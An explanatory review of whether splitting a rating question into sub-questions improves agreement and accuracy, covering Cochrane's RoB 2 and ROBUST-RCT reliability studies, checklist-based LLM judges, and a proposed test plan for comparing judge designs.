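Researchers who review the evidence for a treatment must judge how far flaws in each trial could have distorted its result. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes such reviews, first introduced a tool that split this judgement into separate ones for several kinds of bias, but raters still often disagreed. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, a plan for a study of rater training, lists previously reported kappas for agreement between raters, from 0.13 for selective reporting of results to 0.74 for how the trial generated its random sequence.

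The 2019 paper *RoB 2* mentions this moderate reliability among the problems that its revised tool, also called RoB 2, was meant to solve. The tool is among the most elaborate decompositions in regular use and has five domains of bias. Within each domain, raters answer "signalling questions" about the trial, and an algorithm turns the answers into a proposed rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

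In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters independently apply the tool to a random sample of 70 trials, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Judgement | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.53 |
| Departures from the planned treatment, for the effect of being assigned to it | 0.04 | −0.06 to 0.14 |
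| Departures from the planned treatment, for the effect of following it | 0.21 | 0.11 to 0.31 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Selection of the reported result | 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| **Overall risk of bias** | **0.16** | **0.08 to 0.24** |

The raters had medium to high expertise and followed the official guidance, but they held no joint practice session beforehand. Minozzi and colleagues attribute the difficulties to unfamiliar terms, the wording of the signalling questions, changes from the previous tool, and raters' poor knowledge of the trials' subject matter. The result shows that a detailed list of sub-questions did not ensure agreement, even among experienced raters. It doesn't show that the signalling questions reduced agreement, because nobody in the study gave a single direct rating for comparison.

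Practice alone did not help either, as the raters became faster but their overall agreement fell. *Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool*, an earlier report by Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues on the first 30 trials, gave an overall kappa of 0.27 and an average time of 34 minutes. The average for all 70 trials was 28 minutes, so the last 40 took about 23 or 24 minutes each.

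The combination rule makes agreement on the overall rating harder, because a trial is low risk overall only if it is low risk in all five domains. Suppose a trial deserves "low" in every domain, and two raters each independently make a wrong objection to each domain 10 per cent of the time. They will agree on any one domain 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). But each will call the whole trial low risk about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), so they will agree on whether it is low risk overall about 52 per cent of the time (0.59² + 0.41²).

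The rule also leaves room for judgement. Raters can call a trial high risk if it raises some concerns in several domains and they think these together seriously weaken confidence in the result. Enumerators in 1950 faced much the same problem when they had to decide how many minor defects made a home dilapidated.

### Instructions for the cases at hand

Agreement improved when raters decided in advance how to apply the questions to a particular set of trials. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, studied four raters working on a review of cannabis treatments for multiple sclerosis. The raters first tried RoB 2 on five trials, with an overall kappa of −0.15, slightly worse than chance. The team then wrote instructions for answering each signalling question for this disease and these treatments. With the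 instructions, kappa was 0.11 for those five trials and 0.42 for the other 11.

The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier trials. But the raters in the 2020 study had much more practice without agreeing more, which suggests that the instructions, or the discussion that went into them, made a difference. The practice session and writing the instructions took about 40 hours, or two and a half hours for each of the 16 trials. The average time to assess a trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41.

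A team using the older Cochrane tool had followed similar rules. One question was whether the staff enrolling patients could have known which treatment the next patient would get. According to *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, the team rated a trial low risk on this question only if it allocated treatments centrally or used envelopes that were opaque, sealed and in numbered order. If a trial used envelopes but its report didn't describe all three safeguards, the team answered "unclear". On several domains, and on the overall rating, the team's kappas were much higher than those in earlier studies. In *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, the team suggests that its rules and intensive training could partly explain this.

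But their ratings agreed poorly with those of Cochrane's own reviewers. Each team can become consistent by writing its own rules, but those rules may differ between teams. Agreement within a team may be enough for a single review, but comparing ratings across reviews requires teams to share their rules as well as their questions.

### A simpler tool

In *Development of ROBUST-RCT*, Wang, Keitz and colleagues (2025) argue that RoB 2 is too complicated for the junior researchers who often do the rating. Their alternative has six core items, each rated in two steps. The rater first says what happened, for example whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, and then judges how much risk of bias this created. A reader can therefore see whether two raters disagreed about the facts or about the risk those facts created.

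Wang and colleagues tested drafts on 15 junior reviewers, who thought aloud as they rated a difficult trial. Four of the first five gave wrong answers to a question about whether the trial had analysed patients in their originally assigned groups. The developers dropped that question from the core list and changed a related one on missing data. After that, the junior reviewers consistently answered the core items correctly, meaning in line with two of the developers. The test is therefore better evidence that the questions are understandable than that the answers are right.

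In slides for a methods meeting, Cochrane (2025) criticised the new tool for letting each review team set its own percentages for how much missing data creates a risk of bias. Different teams will choose different cut-offs and so reach different judgements. A percentage also ignores why the data are missing. Losing 10 per cent of patients may be harmless if they moved house, but not if they stopped coming because the treatment made them ill. Cochrane also suggested that the tool's optional items could reduce reliability, and asked how reviewers should use the ratings without an overall verdict.

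There is little evidence yet on whether the simpler tool improves agreement. *Assessment of Bias in Clinical Trials with LLMs Using ROBUST-RCT* describes the first study of its reliability, but the main analysis compares language models with a human consensus on only 54 judgements per model. A better test for human raters would have several separate teams assess the same trials, some using RoB 2 and others ROBUST-RCT.

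### Agreeing on the verdict for different reasons

Raters can agree well on an overall rating while disagreeing about its parts. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a 2026 review, used another tool with signalling questions. Two reviewers independently rated 31 studies and agreed on the overall rating for 30, but their agreement on individual signalling answers was only 52.8 per cent.

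Two reviewers can agree on the overall rating but disagree on individual questions when one serious flaw is enough for a bad rating. One may object to how a study chose its patients and the other to how it analysed the data, and both will mark it down. More detailed answer options also make reviewers less likely to give exactly the same answer to an individual question.

Almost all the studies received the same overall rating, so the reviewers would have agreed on most of them by chance. The review reports an adjusted kappa of 0.94, which is 2 × 0.968 − 1. This formula always treats chance agreement as 50 per cent, however common each rating is. The 0.94 is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers could tell a sound study from a flawed one. The reviewers also often disagreed about which flaw a study had, which a researcher would need to know to fix it.

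### When splitting the question has helped

Decomposition helps most when raters judge the whole badly but know something about the parts. This was true of the students who estimated tobacco production, but not of examiners in clinical tests, who already agreed well when they used global scales. A designer should therefore measure how well raters do with the single question before replacing it. If experts already agree with each other and with an outside standard, a long checklist may add work without improving the ratings.

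Raters also need to know how each sub-question applies to the cases they are rating. In the cannabis review, the team found a complete lack of agreement on the first five trials, before rating the rest. A pilot of that size takes little work, and the designer can learn from the disputed answers what the instructions have to cover. Having raters who didn't help write the instructions apply them to new cases would show whether other people can use them.

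The parts also have to reward what the designer cares about. The designer can check this by scoring a few performances that experts consider excellent and a few that are merely thorough.

It can also help to hide the running total from raters. In *Blind versus visible checkbox grading*, assessors marked handwritten mathematics by ticking preset boxes, with the resulting grade either visible or hidden. Hiding the grade improved agreement when the marking scheme was strict. Assessors who can see that a pupil is one point short of a pass may be tempted to reconsider a box, and some will give in more easily than others.

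Some qualities depend so much on how the parts fit together that examples work better than sub-questions. *Benchmark rating procedure best of both worlds* reports two studies in which raters judged pupils' writing by comparing it with sample texts of known quality. Their scores were in line with both holistic and analytic ratings, but depended less on the rater and the task. The same samples worked for different tasks, at least within one genre, whereas a checklist for a letter of complaint would need rewriting for a letter of thanks.

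## Tests with language models as judges

Researchers can have one LLM judge rate the same texts with a vague question and again with a checklist. Each request starts afresh, so answering the checklist doesn't affect the judge's answer to the vague question, as it would for a person. Rating 1,600 summaries this way costs only a few dollars with a small model. In these tests, a checklist usually makes different judges agree with each other more. The results conflict on whether it also brings their ratings closer to human ratings, and much of the conflict comes from what the checklist was compared with in each study.

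### How a checklist judge works

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CheckEval*, describe a typical procedure. To rate the fluency of summaries, for example, it goes roughly like this:

1. People divide fluency into narrower qualities, such as formatting, grammar, completeness and readability.
2. They write yes-or-no questions for each, worded so that yes is always the better answer. One is "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?"
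3. A language model adds questions. Some cover new ground, and others narrow an existing question, for example to the spelling of names.
4. The model then removes duplicates, questions that belong to another quality, and questions where yes wouldn't mean better.
5. The judge answers the remaining questions, several in each request.
6. The score is the share of yes answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

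People do the first step because Lee and colleagues found that models confused qualities such as coherence and fluency when they did it themselves. Models were better at adding questions. Human checkers approved more than 90 per cent of the additions, though they thought the filter had missed one or two duplicates for each quality. Removing these duplicates hardly changed the results.

Other methods differ mainly in where the questions come from. *Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) presents BinEval, in which a model writes the questions from the task instructions and the judge answers each one independently. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan) distinguishes five strategies for generating a checklist and provides software that connects any of them to the same scoring step.

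### Judges agree more with each other

Lee and colleagues tested their method with 12 judge models on news summaries and on replies in conversations. Each judge also rated the same texts with G-Eval, a widely used prompt that asks for one score on each quality. The table shows Fleiss' kappa for agreement between the judges.

| Judges | Summaries, one score | Summaries, checklist | Conversations, one score | Conversations, checklist |
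|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Three large open models | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Three small open models | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Agreement rose in every row, but the size of the rise is uncertain. The paper's headline figure is an average rise of 0.45, which matches its results for Krippendorff's alpha, but the average rise with Fleiss' kappa is only 0.23. The two measures give almost identical values for the checklist but very different ones for G-Eval (0.01 and 0.51 for the large models on conversations), probably because they treat the rating scale differently. The checklist figures also seem to describe agreement on individual yes-or-no answers, but people using the scores need to know whether judges agree on the totals.

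A test on medical research questions did compare final scores. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, collected 12,553 biomedical questions that researchers have not yet settled, so there is no correct answer to grade against. Instead, a strong model drafts five to eight criteria for each question. The list is then frozen, so every judge uses the same one. A criterion can require the answer to mention a fact, admit an uncertainty or back a claim with evidence, or it can forbid something, such as inventing a citation. Each has a weight w of 1, 2 or 3, and the judge gives it a value v of 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

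score = Σwᵢvᵢ / Σwᵢ.

One question is whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Under the checklist, an answer must mention a particular protein that such treatments might target, acknowledge that none of these treatments has entered an Alzheimer's trial, and avoid claiming that any is proven. Suppose these criteria have weights of 2, 3 and 3. An answer that meets the first and third but says only that the research is at an early stage gets half credit for the second, and scores (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 1) / 8 ≈ 0.81.

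The rank correlation between judges was 0.35 when they scored answers on a few abstract qualities and 0.82 when they used the frozen checklists. This large improvement makes a benchmark's results depend less on the choice of judge. But two judges can easily agree on whether an answer names the protein, even if the protein doesn't matter. It is on the checklist because a model included it in the draft, so the judges don't assess its importance. Jeong leaves the comparison with human experts to later work, so the result can't show that the scores became more accurate. Agreement between judges can rise without accuracy improving, as Han and Kim found when clearer rubrics raised agreement between judges but not with people.

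### Are the judges closer to people?

Lee and colleagues compared their judges' ratings with human ratings. Averaged over the 12 models, the rank correlation for summaries was 0.40 with G-Eval and 0.48 with the checklist. For conversations, it was 0.48 with G-Eval and 0.55 with the checklist.

Much of this gain came from models that had done badly when asked for one score. On summaries, GPT-4o rose from 0.32 to 0.50 and Mistral-Small from 0.18 to 0.45, while GPT-4 Turbo only went from 0.51 to 0.52. On conversations, Mistral-Small fell from 0.58 to 0.47. A judge that already handles the single question well will therefore probably gain less than average.

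The checklist judge also wrote more than the G-Eval judge, which gave only a number, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference. A third method, SEEval, had the judge explain each score, and its averages were 0.41 and 0.48, hardly better than G-Eval's. But a finer scale may have helped. A judge that gives whole numbers from 1 to 5 rates many summaries the same, while the share of yes answers to 25 questions can take 26 values and so separates them.

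Three people also applied the checklist to 20 of the summaries, and their scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the original human ratings. So people who follow the checklist don't quite reproduce the ratings people give directly, and a judge that answered every question exactly as they did wouldn't either.

Cho and colleagues report that BinEval matches or beats G-Eval and another established method, UniEval, on the same two kinds of text, and does especially well at checking whether summaries are factually consistent with their sources. One would expect yes-or-no questions to work best there, because a judge can check facts one by one. They also found that BinEval's scores were spread more like people's and didn't bunch at the top of the scale, which made it easier to tell a borderline summary from a clearly flawed one. A designer can use the individual answers, unlike a single score, to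 improve the prompt that produced the text.

### When one good rubric is the competition

G-Eval is a reasonable baseline, but it isn't the best single-question method. In three studies from 2026, decomposition did less well against stronger alternatives.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, compares five ways of using language models as judges. The judges graded school essays and how far AI models had complied with harmful requests. The simplest method gave the judge the full rubric in one request and asked for one score. In the decomposition method, another model turned the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm chose their weights. The table shows the average distance from human scores as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

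| Judge | Essays, one rubric | Essays, decomposed | Harmful requests, one rubric | Harmful requests, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 |

Decomposition was worse in all ten comparisons, though the difference was negligible for GPT-4.1 on essays. It was much worse on harmful requests, where the human score was the sum of three people's yes-or-no verdicts and so was 0 or 3 whenever they agreed. A weighted average of nine subcriteria will often fall between those values, which may explain part of the error.

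These results are evidence against having a model write the parts of a rubric and software set the weights. Dev and colleagues got different results when experts had written the parts. They tested judges on 48 answers about biology, using rubrics that listed up to 22 points to look for per question. Checking each point in a separate request reduced the error of the three smaller judges, from 0.26 to 0.16 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and slightly increased the error of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Most of these differences are within sampling error. The judges used the same lists with and without separate requests, so the comparison tests the effect of separating the requests but not whether the lists themselves helped.

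Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, looked at essays and at how well AI answers followed instructions. For the second task, experts had given 250 answers an overall score from 1 to 5 and had also answered yes-or-no questions about each part of the instruction. GPT-4o then did both. Agreement with the experts, measured by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was as follows:

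| What GPT-4o did | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Gave an overall score | 0.54 |
| Answered all the questions in one request | 0.17 |
| Answered each question in a separate request | 0.46 |

Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern. The judges answered yes far too often when they got all the questions in one request. Sending the questions separately removed most of the problem. This can't be a general rule about LLM judges, since Lee and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in a pilot test and Rao and Callison-Burch found mostly small differences. But the result is a reason to check the share of yes answers before trusting a checklist that a judge fills in all at once.

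The remaining gap, between 0.46 and 0.54, is hard to interpret because Huynh and colleagues compared overall scores with the experts' overall scores, but checklist results with the experts' checklist results. They also didn't test whether the gap was larger than chance would produce. The correlation between the experts' overall scores and their checklist results was only 0.53 (tau), so the two kinds of rating measure somewhat different things even when the same people give both.

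Neither kind of rubric was consistently better for scoring essays. GPT-4o's scores for separate qualities matched people's scores slightly better than its overall scores did on one of three essay topics, and mostly did no better on the other two. Huynh and colleagues suggest that splitting helped where the overall rubric was especially complicated, but with three topics this is only a guess.

SESSE, a method from Apple, takes its questions from the judge's own mistakes. Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026, *SESSE*) first had a judge choose the better of two AI answers in 1,985 pairs where the correct choice was known. For the pairs it got wrong, the judge then wrote questions that might have prevented the mistakes, each with a condition for when it applies. For new pairs, the judge answers the relevant questions with A, B or "not applicable", and the majority decides the choice. They tested the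 method on 1,000 other pairs.

| Judge | Overall choice | SESSE | Pairs on which SESSE tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% |

The difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. The accuracy figures leave out ties, which overstates SESSE's accuracy. If a coin toss settled each tie, Qwen's accuracy would be 0.787 × 66.3 + 0.213 × 50 ≈ 62.8 per cent. When Qwen judged each pair overall, it was right about 69.1 per cent of the time, including on the tied pairs, so the real gap is nearer 6 points than 3.5. SESSE also had the advantage of 1,985 labelled pairs that the overall judge didn't have, and could take around 282 requests per pair at full length. Qwen's best accuracy was the same with questions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash,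 so better questions wouldn't have helped it.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of request. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on requests that an AI should refuse rose from 75.9 to 91.5 per cent with SESSE, because the questions directed it to check whether the AI had refused. On requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, its accuracy fell by more than a quarter because it applied the questions about refusal there too. A checklist can correct one error but cause the opposite one, so overall accuracy may not change.

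### What a split answer leaves out

Many methods for checking facts split an answer into separate claims and compare each with a trusted source. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether this helps when an answer can also be incomplete. The judge sees a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the reference supports the candidate fully, partly or not at all. An answer that leaves something out counts as partly supported.

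Suppose the question is when the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States, came about. The reference answer gives the dates when Congress passed it and the states ratified it, but the candidate answer gives only the ratification date, 6 December 1865. A judge that splits the candidate into claims checks that one date against the reference and marks the answer fully supported, without checking whether the candidate left anything out. A judge that splits the reference checks the candidate for both dates and finds that one is missing.

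Zhang compared these two methods with a judge that followed a single rubric covering correctness and completeness, and a judge that split both answers. The main test used 200 complete and 200 incomplete candidate answers to questions from ASQA, where each question is ambiguous and has several correct answers.

| What the judge did | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
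| Split the candidate | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Followed one rubric | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Split both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |
| Split the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |

When the two weaker judges split the candidate answer into parts, they scored only a little above the 50 per cent that a judge would get by calling every answer complete. They recognised 16 and 12.5 per cent of the incomplete answers. When they split the reference instead, they recognised 87 and 74.5 per cent, using about 28 per cent more text than with the single rubric.

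Splitting the candidate did better on a set of questions whose wrong answers were popular misconceptions. All four judges Zhang tested were at least as accurate with splitting as with the single rubric, and two were clearly more accurate, by about 3 percentage points. A misconception is a claim in the candidate, so it appears in a list of the candidate's claims.

The wording of the prompts doesn't seem to explain the results on ASQA. Zhang wrote three versions of the prompt for splitting the candidate answer, one of which explicitly asked about completeness, and three versions of the single-rubric prompt. On a sample of 50 answers, Opus 4.6 scored 78 per cent with every splitting prompt and 88 to 94 per cent with the single-rubric prompts.

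The output format may explain more than Zhang suggests. In another check on 50 answers, the judge followed the single rubric but had to fill in fields for supported and unsupported claims. Opus 4.6 scored 80 per cent, close to the 78 per cent for splitting the candidate and below the 88 per cent for the rubric in its normal format. Perhaps a judge overlooks missing claims simply because the form has no field for them. The difference between 80 and 88 per cent is only four answers out of 50, so this needs a larger test.

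Zhang also made the labels in a way that rewards completeness. The "complete" candidates were copies of the reference, and the "incomplete" ones contained the first half of its listed answers. Splitting the reference is almost the same as how the labels were made, so the 97.5 per cent shows that the judge can enforce completeness, but not that people would want it to.

Zhang personally labelled 60 of the candidates and judged nine of the ten incomplete ones from ASQA good enough to count as fully supported. The date of ratification, for example, is a correct answer even without the date in Congress. Under these labels, with Opus 4.6 as the judge, splitting the candidate gave 54 correct verdicts, the single rubric 52 and splitting the reference 50. These differences are tiny, and one person's labels prove little about people in general. But splitting the reference had earlier beaten splitting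 the candidate by nearly 20 points, so the comparison had the same problem as a vague judgement question: its result depended on how "supported" was interpreted.

For the railway chatbot, this favours giving the judge an expert's list of essential facts to look for. The list has to contain only what customers need. In a further test with answers that language models wrote, judges that split the reference marked most of the full answers as incomplete. Some of those answers probably did lack something in the reference, but a customer might not have needed it.

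### What can pass for an effect of decomposition

A study can report that a checklist beats a single score, and be right, even though splitting the question contributed nothing.

As with human raters, the checklist may help simply by telling the judge more about what the vague word means. At T-Tech, the judge agreed with experts more when it was only given the checklist to read. Examples can have a larger effect than decomposition. When Huynh and colleagues kept the sub-questions about essays the same but gave GPT-4o examples and more context, its agreement with people on word choice rose from 0.45 to 0.55 for one essay topic. If only the checklist version of a prompt has examples, their effect will look like an effect of the checklist.

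Human ratings can also affect a checklist's scores through its weights. Suppose people rate four answers 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the judge rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge's ranking matches theirs, but each score is one point too high. Fitting the checklist's weights to human ratings will reduce this error from 1 point to 0, but so would subtracting one point from the judge's overall score. Marcheggiani and colleagues (2026) found no gain from decomposition over a fair baseline, and traced gains in earlier work to human labels used for training.

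Fitted weights can also do harm. Dev and colleagues fitted theirs to 85 essays written by a language model. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the decomposed rubric had an error of 0.090 on those essays but 0.142 on real ones. The other two judges they tried on both sets also had errors more than 50 per cent higher on the real essays, evidently because pupils write differently from a model imitating them.

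The baseline matters just as much. Dev and colleagues also graded the harmful requests with Prometheus, an older model trained for grading, and its error was 0.346. GPT-4.1 with the decomposed rubric had an error of 0.235, which is about a third lower than that of Prometheus but more than twice the 0.098 that GPT-4.1 had with one rubric. If Prometheus had been the only baseline, readers could have credited decomposition with an improvement that came from using a better model.

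The same caution applied to automatic fact-checking before LLMs were used as judges. *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (2022) compared ways of splitting documents and summaries, from whole texts down to parts of sentences. Finer splitting was not always better, and small changes to earlier methods improved them.

Finally, random errors can cancel out when a judge gives 25 answers instead of one score. A judge that rates a text several times, with the vague question reworded each time, gets some of the same benefit without breaking the question into parts.

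### A test plan for LLM judges

To separate these effects, a designer can run four versions of the judge on the same items, with the same model:

| Version | What the judge reads | What the judge gives |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | The vague question and the scale | One score |
| Question repeated | Several wordings of the vague question | One score for each, which the designer averages |
| Checklist shown | The vague question, the checklist and any examples | One score |
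| Checklist answered | The same text as in "checklist shown" | An answer to every sub-question, which the designer combines with equal weights |

"Checklist shown" and "checklist answered" differ only in whether the judge must answer the sub-questions, so comparing them isolates the effect of decomposition. "Question repeated" should use about as much text as "checklist answered", so that extra computation can't explain a difference in their results.

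The test then goes as follows:

1. At least three people independently give each item an overall rating, without seeing the checklist. Four or five hundred items is a sensible number.
2. The designer sets aside about a hundred items for writing questions, choosing examples and fitting weights, and doesn't look at the ratings of the others. Han and Kim kept everything from the same article or conversation on one side of this divide, and didn't extract the human ratings for their test items until they had fixed the plan.
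3. Every version gets the same number of attempts to improve its prompt. Ten drafts of the checklist against one hurried draft of the vague question is not a fair contest.
4. The designer runs all four versions on the remaining items with at least two judge models, and repeats a sample of the requests to see how often a judge changes its answer by chance.
5. If the checklist gets fitted weights, the other versions get the same treatment. For a single score, that means fitting a straight line from the judge's scores to people's ratings of the same hundred items.
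6. The designer counts ties and unusable answers as part of the result, and reports each kind of item separately as well as the total.

The invented results below show the average distance between a judge's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, and people's ratings. The designer converted the share of yes answers to this scale by multiplying it by 4 and adding 1.

| Version | Before fitting | After fitting |
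|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Question repeated | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Checklist shown | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Checklist answered | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The error falls from 1.00 with the question alone before fitting to 0.60 with the answered checklist after fitting. Showing the checklist to the judge accounts for 0.20 of that fall, fitting for 0.18, and making the judge answer the sub-questions for 0.02. A careless study that compared only those two setups might credit the whole fall to decomposition. Its designer could keep the checklist in the prompt, ask for one score, and avoid the expense of collecting separate answers, unless those answers are useful for another reason, such as showing a writer what to fix.

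Whether a small difference between two versions is real depends on the items that only one of them judges correctly. Suppose both versions give yes-or-no verdicts on 400 items, and on 360 they are both right or both wrong. On the other 40, the answered checklist is right 26 times and the shown checklist 14 times. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time, so the designer should collect more items before adopting the longer method. The difference was much clearer in Zhang's comparison on ASQA, where the single rubric with Opus 4.6 did better than splitting the candidate on 30 questions and worse on one.

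The designer can add a test that uses spoiled answers, like those of Qian and colleagues, and doesn't depend on anyone's overall opinion. Each version of the judge rates a good answer and a copy in which one essential fact is missing or wrong. If a version often gives both the same score, the designer can see whether it overlooks omissions, errors or both. Experts should choose which facts to remove or change and confirm that the spoiled answer is worse. Otherwise, the test will reward a judge for penalizing changes that don't matter to readers.

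## When raters agree more but are no more accurate

Replacing a vague question with a specific one can make ratings more reliable but less valid. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its doctors are considerate, but observers disagree about what the word covers. The hospital instead asks, "Did the doctor give the patient their name?" The observers now agree almost perfectly, but they pass a doctor who gives her name and then talks over the patient for ten minutes.

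A standard result from the theory of testing describes the trade-off. If raters' errors are random, the correlation between a rating and the quality it should measure is

c × √r,

where r is the reliability of the rating, and c is the correlation between the quality and whatever the raters consistently respond to. Suppose the vague question has a reliability of 0.40 and a c of 0.9, while the question about names has a reliability of 0.90 and a c of 0.5. One observer's answer then has a correlation with considerateness of 0.57 for the vague question and 0.47 for the precise one. If the hospital averages ten observers, the vague question rises to 0.84 but the precise one only to 0.50. With enough raters, a vague question can easily beat a precise question about the wrong thing.

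### Where the extra agreement comes from

The simplest cause is that some questions are left out. A question about whether the doctor listened is harder to write than one about whether she gave her name, so it may be left off the form.

A form can also impose one group's definition on everyone. SummEval is a widely used set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, which three experts and five crowdworkers rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that each group was consistent. For coherence, the reliability of the average rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. Yet the two groups' averages were almost uncorrelated (0.01 to 0.07, depending on the quality). The largest LLM judge in the study matched the experts fairly well (0.43 to 0.61) and the crowdworkers hardly at all.

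The crowdworkers' ratings varied partly with the article being summarized, but not detectably with the system that wrote the summary, so they are little use for comparing systems. Narayanan could not establish why. A designer who had only those ratings would have seen good agreement and no sign of a problem.

The experts' agreement (alpha) was 0.41 in their first round, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49. It rose to 0.71 in the second round, when they could see each other's earlier scores. They may have corrected mistakes or merely deferred to each other. Either would have raised alpha, so the rise alone doesn't show that their scores became more accurate.

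Finally, raters can agree because they rely on the same superficial features. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue that LLM judges often agree because they all reward formatting, fluency and a confident tone. When judges had to set out relevant subject knowledge and their own biases before writing a rubric, agreement between them fell by 21 to 34 per cent. This drop is consistent with that explanation, but the judges may also have disagreed because they wrote different rubrics.

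The problem seems worse for subjective questions. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges and three people rate the same answers to questions about culture. For answer quality, agreement between the LLM judges and the people was 88 per cent of the agreement among the people. For two more subjective rubrics, it was only 58 and 66 per cent.

### Rewriting the criteria that judges dispute

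Han and Kim tested whether clearer sub-criteria make LLM judges agree more with people or only with each other. The five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They rated 400 SummEval summaries, 1,000 HealthBench items and 360 conversation replies, all of which people had already rated. Han and Kim used a fifth of each set to find the disputed sub-criteria and the rest for the test.

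Rewriting almost any part of a rubric might raise agreement, especially if the rewrite adds examples. Han and Kim therefore included a control in which the same model rewrote an equal number of sub-criteria, chosen at random from those the procedure had not selected. Each cell below gives alpha between the judges, then the judges' agreement with people. The measure of agreement with people differs between sets, so those figures are comparable only within a column.

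| Rubric | News summaries | Medical answers | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 / 0.501 | 0.375 / 0.681 | 0.659 / 0.730 |
| Split into a list | 0.556 / 0.480 | 0.358 / 0.681 | 0.663 / 0.730 |
| List, disputed items rewritten | 0.646 / 0.494 | 0.362 / 0.659 | 0.685 / 0.735 |
| List, random other items rewritten | 0.572 / 0.516 | 0.359 / 0.665 | 0.678 / 0.748 |

They fixed nine comparisons in advance, three for each set. In each set, they tested whether rewriting the disputed items raised alpha relative to the original rubric, whether it raised alpha relative to the control, and whether it changed agreement with people. They counted a rise in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95 per cent interval excluded zero.

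Only the summaries met that standard. Alpha rose by 0.069 over the original rubric (interval 0.046 to 0.092) and by 0.074 over the control, so it mattered which items the model rewrote. But agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021), which is consistent with a small improvement or a slightly larger loss. For conversations, alpha rose by 0.027, too little to meet the standard. For medical answers, alpha did not detectably change, and agreement with physicians fell by 0.023, which was not significant after correction for the nine tests.

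Merely splitting the rubric into a list lowered alpha by 0.021 for summaries and 0.017 for medical answers, though the second difference could be due to chance. On all three sets, the judges also agreed less with people when the model rewrote the disputed items than when it rewrote the random ones. These differences were small, between 0.007 and 0.022, and each could be due to chance.

Judges could plausibly agree more without becoming more accurate, because a model that rewrites criteria using only their disagreements has no information about what the human raters meant. Suppose the judges are split over whether a summary that lists unconnected facts is "well organised". The model rewrites the criterion to count such a summary as well organised, and all five judges follow it. If the experts thought otherwise, the judges now agree on the wrong answer. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement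 to find the ambiguous criteria, then settling their meaning with a small set of human ratings or the original instructions.

Some features of the experiment limit how far its results generalise. Three of the five judges were Claude models, as was the model that rewrote the criteria. In the medical set, that model rewrote only 5 of 34 criteria, which covered 15 per cent of the test items, so even a real benefit would have been hard to see.

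In a trial run before the experiment, Haiku and Luna agreed on a wrong judgement. One HealthBench criterion passes an answer only if it asks no follow-up questions, but both passed an answer that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Haiku correctly explained that such an answer should fail, then recorded the criterion as "met". The negative wording probably caused the mistake, which is a reason to ask "Does the answer ask a follow-up question?" and have the combination rule treat yes as a fail.

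### What an average hides

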